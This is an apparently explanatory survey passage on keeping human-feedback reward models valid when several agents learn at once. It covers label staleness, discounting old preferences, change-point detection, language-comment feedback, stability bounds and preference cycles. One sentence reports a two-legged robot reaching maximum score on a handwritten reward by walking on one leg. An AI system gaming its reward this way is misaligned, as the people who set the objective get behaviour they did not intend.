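Suppose evaluators keep comparing the same two actions. The probability that they prefer the first is near 0.5 and changes by 0.001 with each label. The engineer estimates this probability by averaging the last $n$ labels. Chance makes the average wrong by about $0.5/\sqrt n$. The labels are also about $n/2$ labels old on average, so the change in the probability adds an error of about $0.0005n$. The last column gives the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors.

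| Labels averaged | Sampling error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Going from 100 labels to 400 halves the sampling error but almost triples the combined error. The combined error is lowest, at 0.069, with about 79 labels, and collecting labels for longer doesn't reduce it further. If the preference changed eight times as fast, the best number of labels would fall to about 20 and the error would double. In the corridor, the preference would change by 0.001 per label near the switching point if robot 2's chance of keeping left fell by 0.0008 per label. At that rate, the chance would fall from 0.9 to 0.2 over 875 labels.

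*BECON* (2026), a method for agents whose objectives and budgets drift, has the same two terms in its analysis. It derives a bound on staleness that grows in proportion to the length of the history, and assumes that estimation error falls with the square root of that length.

The engineer can also use a weighted average instead of a fixed window, giving each label slightly less weight than the next one. If each label gets 0.98 times the weight of the next, the average is as noisy as a window of 99 labels and lags by the same amount under steady drift. The two methods differ after a sudden change. Once 25 new labels have arrived, labels from before the change still make up 75% of the window but only 60% of the weighted average. After 100 new labels, the window contains no old ones, but they still make up 13% of the weighted average.

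Not updating at all is worse in the long run. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that when preferences can switch, the total loss of an agent that ignores feedback on its actions can grow in proportion to time. If an agent instead updates after its first mistake following each switch, its total mistakes are proportional to the number of switches. The proof assumes that one piece of feedback reveals the right action, but preference labels are noisier. When robot 2 keeps left 90% of the time, 18% of the answers favour the wrong side, so one surprising label is only weak evidence that anything has changed.

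### Rescoring stored experience

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. Each record contains a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. If the reward comes from a reward model, retraining that model makes the stored rewards out of date. Christiano's team avoided this by training the agent only on fresh experience, which requires much more of it.

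Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead rescore the whole buffer:

1. The agent first explores without any human feedback, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show varied behaviour.
2. An evaluator compares pairs of clips, usually ones where the reward model is unsure of the answer.
3. The system adds the answers to its dataset and retrains the reward model.
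4. The new model rescores every record in the buffer.
5. The agent trains on the buffer and collects new experience, and the system returns to step 2.

With 1,400 answers from a script, the method matched an agent trained on the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. Even with up to 2,100 answers, the researchers' version of the Christiano team's method fell short of its own counterpart trained on the true reward. In ten runs with a four-legged robot, rescoring improved performance significantly, and the initial exploration improved it further.

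The researchers also acted as evaluators in short trials. They taught a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano's team had used 900. A two-legged robot trained on a handwritten reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, and the researchers taught it to use both with 200 comparisons. Each of these experiments had a single learner.

Rescoring updates the reward model's predictions but leaves people's labels unchanged. PEBBLE keeps every old label in its dataset and gives old labels the same weight as new ones. If the reward model learns the wrong rewards from those labels because it has no information about the partner, rescoring applies that error to every record.

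Correct rewards may not be enough, because each record also includes what the partner did at the time. Suppose 80% of robot 1's buffer comes from the period when robot 2 kept left 90% of the time, and the rest from the current period, when it keeps left 20% of the time. Robot 2 therefore keeps left in 76% of the recorded meetings. Even if a joint reward model scores every record correctly, left earns an average of 1.52 across the buffer and right earns 0.72, so robot 1 learns to keep left. With its present partner, keeping left earns an average of 0.4, while keeping right would earn 2.4.

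The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy that dates from 2017. The system stores each record with a "fingerprint", such as the training iteration or policy version, and gives the fingerprint to the learner as an input. The learner can then partly distinguish experience with different partners. An engineer could tag preference labels in the same way to give the reward model some information about which partner the evaluator saw.

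Mu and colleagues use both rescoring and regular new labels with several learners. Their experiments removed both at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

### Giving old preferences less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, discount the labels themselves. Their method, NS-DPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to give it than a fixed reference model. It then adjusts the trained model until these scores predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. NS-DPO adds a weight for age:

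$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,a_i)-h_\theta(x_i,a_i')\big), \qquad h_\theta(x,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer that the evaluator preferred to $a_i'$ for prompt $x_i$ at time $t_i$, $T$ is the present, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The parameter $\tau$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\gamma$ discounts the past instead of the future. With $\gamma=0.95$, labels from the latest step count fully, labels from 14 steps earlier about half as much, and labels from 50 steps earlier 8% as much. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO.

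The same weights would help in the corridor. Suppose the labels span 100 steps and robot 2 changes its behaviour halfway through. With equal weights, a reward model whose only input is robot 1's action scores right 0.13 above left. With $\gamma=0.95$, it scores right 1.6 above left, much closer to the true gap of 2 under robot 2's current behaviour.

For a simplified class of policies, Son's team prove that the expected shortfall in reward at time $T$ is at most of the order of

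$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters, $n$ is the number of labels, and $B_T$ limits the total distance that the true parameters have moved. If $B_T$ stays fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard methods when preferences don't change. If $B_T$ grows as fast as $\sqrt n$, the bound stops shrinking. A partner that eventually settles can satisfy this condition, but one that keeps changing at a steady rate cannot. The theorem also requires the engineer to know $B_T$ in advance in order to set $\gamma$.

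In a synthetic test with 20 labels at each of 100 steps, preferences changed only during the middle third. NS-DPO and a version of DPO limited to a recent window both handled the change, while ordinary DPO did not. NS-DPO's final accuracy was stable for $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9.

The researchers then trained the language model Llama-2-7b-chat on three datasets with simulated drift. In the first, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt made little difference, perhaps because the model had never seen the test's time step. A fingerprint that records only the training iteration could have the same weakness, whereas a measurement of the partner's behaviour, such as how often it keeps left,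 can return to a value that the model has seen before.

In the other two datasets, the labels switched from one automated judge to another. NS-DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When preferences did not change, NS-DPO did about as well as DPO. But in the dataset where the judge switched from helpfulness to safety, the researchers used the date of the switch to set $\gamma$, so that labels from before the switch had at most about 1% of the weight of the newest ones. An engineer would rarely know when a partner's behaviour changed. These experiments also had only one learner and no live human feedback.

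Discounting labels only by age also weakens those that are still correct. *PEARL* (2026) proposes forgetting selectively when only some preferences have changed. It proves that if few have changed, selective forgetting adds less total uncertainty than forgetting everything at the same rate. For example, if robot 2 changes sides, an engineer has reason to discount labels about which side to take but not those about how to load a parcel.

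Adjusting the discount factor automatically can also fail. *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011) describes an agent that updates this factor itself while tracking an opponent's strategy. When the factor started at 0.99, the agent failed to follow the opponent's first sudden change. When it started at 0.95, the agent followed the first change but missed the second.

### Detecting a change

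Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for changes in the rewards that a team earns. Their detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), has three steps:

1. After each episode $e$, average the total rewards of the last eight episodes to get $\bar R_e$.
2. Let $\Delta_e$ be the change in this average since the previous episode, and measure how sharply the average is changing:
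$$V_e=\tfrac{1}{3}\big(2\Delta_e^2+V_{e-1}\big)$$
3. Compare the latest ten values of $V$ with a sample of the values just before them, and raise an alarm if the two distributions differ enough.

The last step uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It equals 1 when the samples don't overlap, and PPR raises an alarm when it exceeds 0.92.

The researchers tested PPR with two agents. A speaker saw a goal's colour and sent a message to a listener, which had to move to the correct landmark. Halfway through the 40,000 episodes, the researchers either changed the landmarks' colours or rewarded the landmark farthest from the original goal. They compared PPR with two simpler detectors, one without step 2 and one that tested the raw rewards. The table gives averages over three runs.

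| Detector | Change | Episodes until the first alarm after the change | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | Reward | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| PPR | Colours | 262 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Without step 2 | Reward | 104 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| Without step 2 | Colours | 52 | 300.3 | 295.7 |
| Raw rewards | Reward | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
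| Raw rewards | Colours | 4,178 (detected in one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 |

The shortest delays, those of the detector without step 2, are about what chance would produce, because it raised an alarm about every 67 episodes even before the change. PPR raised an alarm only about every 2,000 episodes before the change, so its delays of around 250 episodes suggest that it did respond. But there were only three runs, and the researchers chose PPR's settings partly by looking at the same runs with the colour change. Averaging ten episodes instead of eight in step 1 increased the delay in those runs from 262 to 1,100 episodes.

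An engineer who discarded old feedback at every PPR alarm would have done so about eight to eleven times before anything changed. The engineer might do better to ask evaluators a few new questions after an alarm, and to discount the old labels only if the answers conflict with them.

PPR is also less suited to gradual changes, which produce only small values of $V$, and a learning partner may change gradually. An alarm does not show whether the cause is the partner, the task or the agent itself. The researchers imposed both changes themselves, used task rewards instead of human feedback, and did not test what the team should do after an alarm.

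If an agent can see its partner's actions, it can monitor those instead. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) does this to detect switches among a fixed set of known policies, without using rewards. Fast switches remain difficult to detect. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) found that detection became less accurate when an opponent switched quickly, because the opponent could change again before the agent had adapted.

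### Pausing the team for comments

An engineer can also stop the agents from learning while a person judges them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, do this with comments in ordinary language:

1. The agents train on their current rewards for 200 iterations of 25 episodes each.
2. Training pauses, and the system records the team while every agent's policy stays fixed.
3. A person watches the recording and comments, for example that the red chef should get the onion.
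4. A language model, GPT-4o, works out which agents the comment concerns, chooses a reward template for each and fills in the details. For the onion comment, the red chef's new reward is minus its distance from the onion.
5. The system adds the new reward to that agent's pool, lowers the weights of the older rewards, and resumes training on the weighted sum.

The comment therefore describes one joint policy. It can start to go out of date as soon as training resumes, because all the agents then change for another 5,000 episodes.

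Each pool starts with the original task reward, and each comment can add another. With $M$ rewards in order from oldest to newest, the decay step is

$$w_m\leftarrow\frac{\alpha^{M-m}w_m}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\alpha^{M-j}w_j}$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of reward $m$ and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Take three equal weights and $\alpha=0.5$. The step multiplies them by 1/4, 1/2 and 1, then rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. As the oldest entry, the task reward loses weight fastest, and one more comment would reduce it to about 3%. Its influence may fall less than this suggests, because a delivered salad earns 200 points, while the distance rewards are only a few points per step.

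The system also checks whether the agents' performance on the original task reward has improved since the previous round. If so, it raises the weight of the newest reward by a small amount. Otherwise, it lowers that weight by the same amount, but never below zero.

The main experiments used a version of *Overcooked* in which three agents, each seeing only its surroundings, had to prepare and deliver a salad. The agents received at most five rounds of feedback over 25,000 episodes, and the researchers used three random seeds. M3HF outperformed three methods without human feedback in every combination of three kitchens and two recipes. It also had a higher win rate than the comparison methods in simulated five-a-side football. The paper doesn't report how many people gave comments.

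The researchers tested simpler versions in a kitchen with a barrier between the agents, using the harder recipe:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Feedback only at the start | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
| Repeated feedback, without assigning comments to agents | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Repeated feedback, without performance-based weights | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Full method | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

Repeated feedback more than doubled the return, but the agents also received more feedback in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having recent comments. A fairer test would compare five comments on the first recording with one comment on each of five successive recordings.

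Another table gives a return of 164.8 ± 1.2 for what appears to be the same kitchen and recipe. That figure comes from iteration 400 of 1,000, while 102.7 may be an average over all of training. The tables may also use different scoring, because the paper gives the penalty for a wrong delivery as 50 in one place and 5 in another. The paper doesn't explain the difference in returns, so it is safer to compare results only within each table. If 164.8 is right, the team did very well after at most two rounds of comments, which makes the value of the later rounds less certain.

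Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that limits the harm from poor feedback. Apart from a small learning error, the team's total improvement on the task reward is at least the sum of the gains from helpful rounds, minus a constant $\delta$ that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. For example, if two helpful rounds add 20 and 15, the total gain is at least $35-\delta$, however many useless comments people give. But $\delta$ may be large, because its formula contains the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. This factor is 200 for the value of $\gamma$ used in the experiments.

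The proof assumes that the system can accurately measure progress on a known task reward and that training nearly maximises whatever reward it is given. Many people use human feedback because they have no such task reward. Even where one exists, it may leave out something that people care about. If someone asks the chefs to keep out of each other's way and this slows deliveries, the system lowers the weight of a valid request. All the agents also learn at once, so a bad new reward for one agent can gain weight because another agent improved.

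In a test with deliberately poor feedback, the agents were told that they had succeeded and had nothing to improve. As a team, they did only slightly worse than without feedback. This is encouraging, but telling agents to make the wrong change is more dangerous than telling them that nothing needs to change. The researchers also tried comments from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, but these were too vague to help much.

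Of the methods covered here, only M3HF combined human feedback with several learners:

| Method | Source of feedback | Number of learners |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Scripts, and the researchers in short trials | One |
| Son and colleagues, NS-DPO | Reward models and survey data | One |
| Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, PPR | None; the detector used task rewards | Two |
| Mu and colleagues, MAGPIE | Scripts | Two to six |
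| Wang and colleagues, M3HF | Human comments, plus a known task reward | Three, or five in football |

### When a partner returns to an old policy

Discounting labels by age treats older ones as less useful, but they can become useful again if a partner returns to an old policy. Suppose robot 2 mostly keeps left for 50 steps, mostly keeps right for another 50, and then returns to its first policy. With $\gamma=0.95$, a reward model whose only input is robot 1's action needs about 14 steps of new labels before it gives left the higher reward again, so evaluators have to repeat answers they had already given correctly.

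Robot 1 could instead keep both sets of labels and use robot 2's behaviour to choose between them, which requires no new human feedback. Suppose robot 2 keeps left in four of the next five meetings. This is about 51 times as likely under its first policy as under its second, so if both policies seemed equally likely before, robot 1 can now be 98% sure that robot 2 has returned to the first. A reward model that takes both robots' actions as input doesn't need separate sets of labels.

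*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes two existing methods, TSF and MESH, that make a similar choice. Both keep a library of strategies and check how well each strategy explains the partner's recent actions. TSF then selects a suitable response, while MESH uses a weighted combination of several strategies. The libraries contain strategies rather than human judgements, but the same approach could retrieve old labels. It works less well if the partner's new policy resembles nothing in the library. For example, if robot 2 keeps left 55% of the time, neither of its earlier policies fits well, and labels from either period could mislead robot 1.

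Storing the old labels doesn't prevent new training from overwriting what a neural network learned from them, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (2021) uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to study the difficulty of learning from recent experience without losing older knowledge. Policies have the same weakness as reward models. *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that many methods for agents that learn together don't guarantee that a policy still works against an opponent's earlier policy.

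One remedy is to keep practising with old versions of the other agents. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019) stores all of an opponent's past policies and picks one at random for each game, which helps prevent a sudden drop in performance against opponents the agent had already beaten. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* that AlphaStar, a system that learned to play *StarCraft II*, also trained against past versions to prevent forgetting. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents play half their episodes against the latest opponent and half against a pool of earlier ones, with more practice against the difficult ones.

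These methods preserve skills in games where the reward is already known. With human feedback, the engineer would also have to keep examples of each old partner in the reward model's training data. Otherwise, the reward model could forget an old partner and give the agent inaccurate scores when it practised with that partner. *MEAL* (2025) is a benchmark in which one agent adapts to eight different *Overcooked* partners in turn. It could help test this if the first partner returned at the end and people supplied the feedback.

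An engineer can leave a label out of current training without deleting it. To use it again, the engineer needs a record of the date and of how the partner behaved when the evaluator gave the label. The partner's recorded behaviour shows whether the label fits the present team. Even if it does, the evaluators' standards may have changed since that date, and a few new comparisons would show whether the old labels still hold.

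## Making the other learners more predictable

An engineer who keeps replacing outdated labels can also change how the agents learn. If each robot changes slowly, or in ways its partner can predict, people's feedback stays valid for longer.

### Five responses to a changing partner

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they treat other agents that may change. They illustrate the groups with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

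| Response | Example | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the change | The agent learns the best reply to an opponent that cooperates a quarter of the time | The opponent switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's last move |
| Forget old experience | Both players keep adjusting to each other's recent play until they settle | The opponent learns by a different method, so the guarantee no longer holds |
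| Prepare for known opponents | The opponent switches at random among strategies the agent knows | The opponent adopts a new strategy |
| Learn models of opponents | The agent learns each strategy as it appears and recognises it if it returns | The opponent reasons about the agent |
| Reason about the opponent's reasoning | The agent works out how the opponent will respond to what it expects the agent to do | Someone has to specify the starting strategies, and the calculation can be very expensive |

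The groups are ordered from the simplest assumptions to the most complex. Discounting old labels by age is a form of forgetting, and keeping separate labels for each of a partner's policies resembles learning models of that partner.

The survey also distinguishes opponents that never change from those that change slowly or abruptly. A single agent can't choose how its partners change, but an engineer who trains the whole team can make sure that every member changes slowly.

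### Taking turns and taking smaller steps

In the corridor, the robots earn 2 if both keep left, 3 if both keep right and 0 otherwise. Robot 1 keeps left with probability $p$ and robot 2 with probability $q$. If each robot moves its probability in the direction that raises its expected reward, the updates are

$$p\leftarrow p+\eta\,(5q-3),\qquad q\leftarrow q+\eta\,(5p-3)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Very large steps turn this into the earlier problem of two robots that keep swapping sides. Smaller steps can prevent it. With $\eta=0.05$, robots that start at $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$ both keep right every time after nine updates, even though they change simultaneously and neither predicts the other.

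Alternating updates, as in the one-agent-at-a-time procedure of Mu's team, also stop the swapping, because robot 2 uses the new value of $p$ instead of the old one. Robot 2's policy is fixed while robot 1 trains, so robot 1's labels cannot go out of date because of its partner. The drawback is that agents must wait their turn to learn. In a team of ten, each agent learns in only one turn out of ten, and its labels may need replacing after the other nine have changed.

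Limiting the size of each update lets everyone learn at once. A common way to do this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min\big(\omega A,\;\text{clip}(\omega,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big],\qquad \omega=\frac{\pi_i(a\mid o)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a\mid o)}$$

Here $A$ is the advantage of action $a$, and $\omega$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps $\omega$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0.2$ and a robot chooses a good action half the time, it gains nothing within that update from raising the probability above 0.6. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes but doesn't prevent them.

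A strict limit on how much robot 2's policy can change per update would let the engineer calculate how long labels are sure to stay correct. Suppose robot 2 keeps left with probability $q = 0.9$, and $q$ can change by at most 0.05 per update. Robot 1's best response changes only when $q$ falls below 0.6, so labels that favour left stay correct for at least six updates. If $q$ started at 0.65, they might stay correct for only one update.

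### How far one group's change can affect the others

With many agents, small changes can add up. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*, derive a limit on this effect. Suppose the agents in group $G$ change their policies from $\tilde\pi$ to $\hat\pi$ while everyone else's policies stay the same. The total expected return of the agents outside the group then changes by at most

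$$\big|J_{\text{others}}(\hat\pi)-J_{\text{others}}(\tilde\pi)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;r_{\max}\sqrt{\sum_{k\in G}D_k}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the others' combined reward in one step, and $D_k$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between agent $k$'s new and old policies in any situation.

The paper prints this bound without the square root over the sum, which is a mistake. Suppose robot 1 always keeps right, and robot 2 goes from keeping right 50% of the time to 51%. Robot 1's expected reward in a single meeting rises by 0.03, from 1.50 to 1.53. The printed bound allows a change of less than 0.001, while the corrected one allows up to 0.06.

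Even the corrected bound is too loose to show how long a label will last. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the same change of one percentage point gives a limit of $200\,r_{\max}$, and no two returns can differ by more than that anyway. The formula is more useful as a guide to what to monitor, which is how far each policy moves and how large the others' rewards can get.

Duan's team use these two quantities to improve demonstrations written by a language model. Their system, RELED, trains simulated cars to find routes through a city:

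1. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, writes driving instructions for every car.
2. The system splits the cars into two random groups. One group follows its instructions while the other follows its current policies, and then they swap roles.
3. The system records which instructions caused unusually low rewards for the other group, and which ones called for actions that a car's own policy would rarely choose.
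4. The language model revises the instructions using this information.
5. Each car trains separately on a mixture of the demonstrations and its own experience.

In step 3, an action that the current policy chooses with probability $x$ has a divergence of $\ln(1/x)$. The divergence is 0.7 for an action chosen half the time and 4.6 for one chosen 1% of the time, so copying the rarer action would be a more abrupt change for the other cars.

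The researchers tested ten cars on street maps of Orlando and Hong Kong, with other traffic on the roads. The table gives average results after training in moderate traffic, with travel times in simulation steps.

| Method | Reward, Orlando | Travel time, Orlando | Reward, Hong Kong | Travel time, Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELED | 782 | 505 | 1,493 | 520 |
| No revision of the instructions | 628 | 554 | 1,103 | 655 |
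| Demonstrations based on shortest paths | 443 | 835 | 1,061 | 771 |
| Independent PPO agents, no demonstrations | 482 | 683 | 865 | 1,241 |

Revising the instructions clearly helped, but the language model also received information about what happened on the demonstrated trips, so the gain may not come from the two stability measures. RELED also had a map and route-planning tools, while each car had information only about the roads leaving the next junction. The rewards came from a formula, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about human judgements.

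The test in step 2 could still be useful for human corrections. Before training robot 1 on a correction, an engineer could let it follow the correction while robot 2 keeps its current policy, and measure how much robot 2 loses.

### Learning speeds, shared critics and models of the partner

Agents can also learn at different speeds. A method called "win or learn fast" gives each agent two step sizes:

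$$\eta_i=\begin{cases}\eta_{\text{slow}} & \text{if } J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})>J_i(\bar\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\\ \eta_{\text{fast}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar\pi_i$ is the average of the agent's past policies. An agent that is doing better than this average changes cautiously, which gives its partners time to adapt. An agent that is doing worse changes quickly. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report a convergence proof for two players with two actions each, provided that both use the method and take extremely small steps. They also describe a variant for encouraging cooperation, which learns slowly when rewards change unexpectedly and fast when they are stable.

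When the reward model is learned from people, this method depends on the quality of their labels. If old labels lead the model to score keeping left highly, robot 1 will count as winning and learn slowly, even while it blocks robot 2. A fixed difference in learning speed avoids this problem. If robot 2 learns much more slowly than robot 1, robot 1 has a nearly constant partner and its labels stay accurate for longer. But robot 2's behavior then largely determines the convention, and if it starts on the left, the pair may settle for a reward of 2 instead of 3.

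A shared critic leaves the partners' behaviour unchanged but helps each agent interpret it. In a simple version, it compares the outcome of each step with its estimate $V(s)$ and then corrects the estimate:

$$A=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha A$$

Every agent uses $A$ to judge its last action, but the critic can only be as good as the reward $r$. If $r$ comes from a reward model that ignores robot 2's action, a better critic will predict the same misleading scores more accurately.

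An agent can also model its partner directly. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, robot 1 estimates $q$ from the share of past meetings in which robot 2 kept left:

$$\hat q\leftarrow\hat q+\frac1n\,(x-\hat q)$$

where $n$ is the number of meetings so far and $x$ is 1 if robot 2 has just kept left and 0 otherwise. Robot 1 then plays the best response to $\hat q$. With the joint reward table described earlier, it needs no new labels for this. But long experience makes the estimate slow to change. If robot 2 keeps left in 90% of the first 1,000 meetings and in 20% after that, robot 1 needs about 750 more meetings before its estimate falls below 0.6. Replacing $1/n$ with a constant 0.05 cuts this to about 11, although the estimate becomes noisier.

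An agent can go further and model how its partner learns. If robot 1 knows that robot 2 follows the update rule above with $\eta=0.05$, it can predict that $q$ will fall by 0.15 per update if it always keeps right. Starting from $q=0.9$, robot 1 would earn 0.3, 0.75, 1.2 and 1.65 per meeting in the first four rounds, but after six updates both robots would keep right and earn 3 per meeting. If robot 1 kept left instead, they would each earn about 2.

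Human feedback could prevent robot 1 from leading its partner to the better convention. While $q$ is above 0.6, an evaluator who correctly compares the immediate expected rewards prefers left, so the labels penalise robot 1 for doing so. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to judge the whole learning period, or robot 1 would need a reward model it can use to plan across several updates.

### The case for ignoring the problem

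Many engineers let each agent learn as if it were alone, and this often works. De Witt and colleagues (2020) found that independent PPO agents could match or outperform agents with centralised training in StarCraft battles. Earlier work also casts doubt on the value of more elaborate methods. Learning the values of joint actions helped only slightly in Claus and Boutilier's experiments, and the corridor robots with small steps solved the problem without modelling each other.

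Independent PPO agents did much worse than RELED in the traffic experiments. RELED's cars also train independently, and the main difference is that they have better examples to learn from, so this result isn't strong evidence against independent learning.

The limits of the objection are clearer when rewards come from people. In the StarCraft and traffic experiments, the simulator scored every new action correctly without human labelling, so an independent agent could learn from fresh experience whenever its partners changed. With human feedback, the agent may have fresh experience but still rely on old judgements. If it ignores the partner, its reward model mixes judgements from different periods. Separate learners did worse in the O-MAPL experiments, but they learned from fixed recordings, so the comparison doesn't test independent learners that collect new labels as they learn.

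A sensible first experiment is therefore to train independent agents with small updates and a reward model that takes all agents' actions as input. This is also a baseline for judging whether a more complicated method is worth the extra effort.

### When people's preferences form a cycle

Another line of research turns preference learning itself into a game. A policy no longer tries to maximise a learned reward. It tries to produce answers that evaluators prefer to an opponent's answers:

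$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y\succ y')$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, and $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that evaluators prefer it to answer $y'$. When one policy's win rate rises, the other's falls by the same amount.

Suppose evaluators comparing three answers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8. No set of reward scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

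Groups can have such cycles even if every member is consistent. If a third of evaluators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, each answer beats the next with probability 0.67. No mixture of consistent rankings of three answers can produce a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.8, so a cycle that strong means some individuals are inconsistent.

The best reply to an opponent that always gives A is C. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so a policy that always switches to the best reply to its last opponent cycles through the three answers forever. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Any answer wins against this mix with probability $(0.5+0.8+0.2)/3=0.5$, so no opponent can expect to win more than half the time.

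One way to reach the equilibrium is to average the policies. After every three best replies, the average gives A, B and C equal weight. This simple average works here because the game is symmetrical. The general guarantee requires learners whose average regret vanishes, and these learners usually change their policies gradually. The current policy may still cycle, so the system has to use the average policy instead of the latest one.

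The other way is to penalise the policy for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best reply to $\pi'$ then becomes

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi')/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often, repeated best replies quickly approach the equilibrium:

| Round | A | B | C |
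|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 54% |
| 2 | 26% | 38% | 36% |
| 3 | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| 4 | 34% | 33% | 33% |

If $\beta$ is below about 0.17, the policy keeps cycling when each update moves it all the way to the best reply, so it also needs smaller steps. The penalty can also move the equilibrium. If the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the equilibrium at $\beta=0.5$ still gives A about 77% of the time. An opponent that always gives C beats it in 71% of comparisons, so a policy that has stopped changing may still be easy to beat.

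### Self-play and the two-step update

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. The method learns a model of pairwise preferences and improves the policy against a mixture of the current and reference policies (Nan, Li and colleagues, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, 2026).

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single learner can play both sides of the game. If two copies start with the same policy and use the same update rule, the symmetry of the game keeps them identical, so only one needs training. Their method, SPO, samples several pieces of behaviour from the policy and rewards each one by how often it beats the others. They prove that the average policy approaches the equilibrium.

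The reward in SPO changes during training even if people's preferences do not. A clip that beats 90% of the agent's early attempts may beat only half of its later ones. People's praise for the virtual dog also depended on its usual behaviour, but in SPO the changing standard is a deliberate part of the algorithm's design.

Programs supplied all the preferences in the SPO experiments. With three answers and cyclic preferences, SPO learned almost exactly the equilibrium, while a method with a reward model typically settled on a single answer. On simulated movement tasks where a true reward explained the preferences, SPO matched or outperformed the reward-model method. On some tasks, random errors in the labels hurt SPO more than the reward-model method, because SPO had no reward model to average them out.

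Storing and running an average of many large language models is impractical, so researchers want the latest policy itself to converge. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, do this with a trial step. Let $\theta_y$ be the policy's score for answer $y$, with higher scores making an answer more likely. The method updates every score as follows:

$$\theta_y^{t+1/2}=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_y^t+\eta\beta\,\theta_y^{\text{ref}}+\eta\,P(y\succ\pi^t)$$

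$$\theta_y^{t+1}=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_y^t+\eta\beta\,\theta_y^{\text{ref}}+\eta\,P(y\succ\pi^{t+1/2})$$

The first line takes a trial step to predict where the policy is heading. The second returns to the starting point and takes the real step, updating against the predicted policy. If the policy mostly gives A, the trial step moves towards C. The real step is then computed against an opponent that has already started to move towards C, which dampens the cycle.

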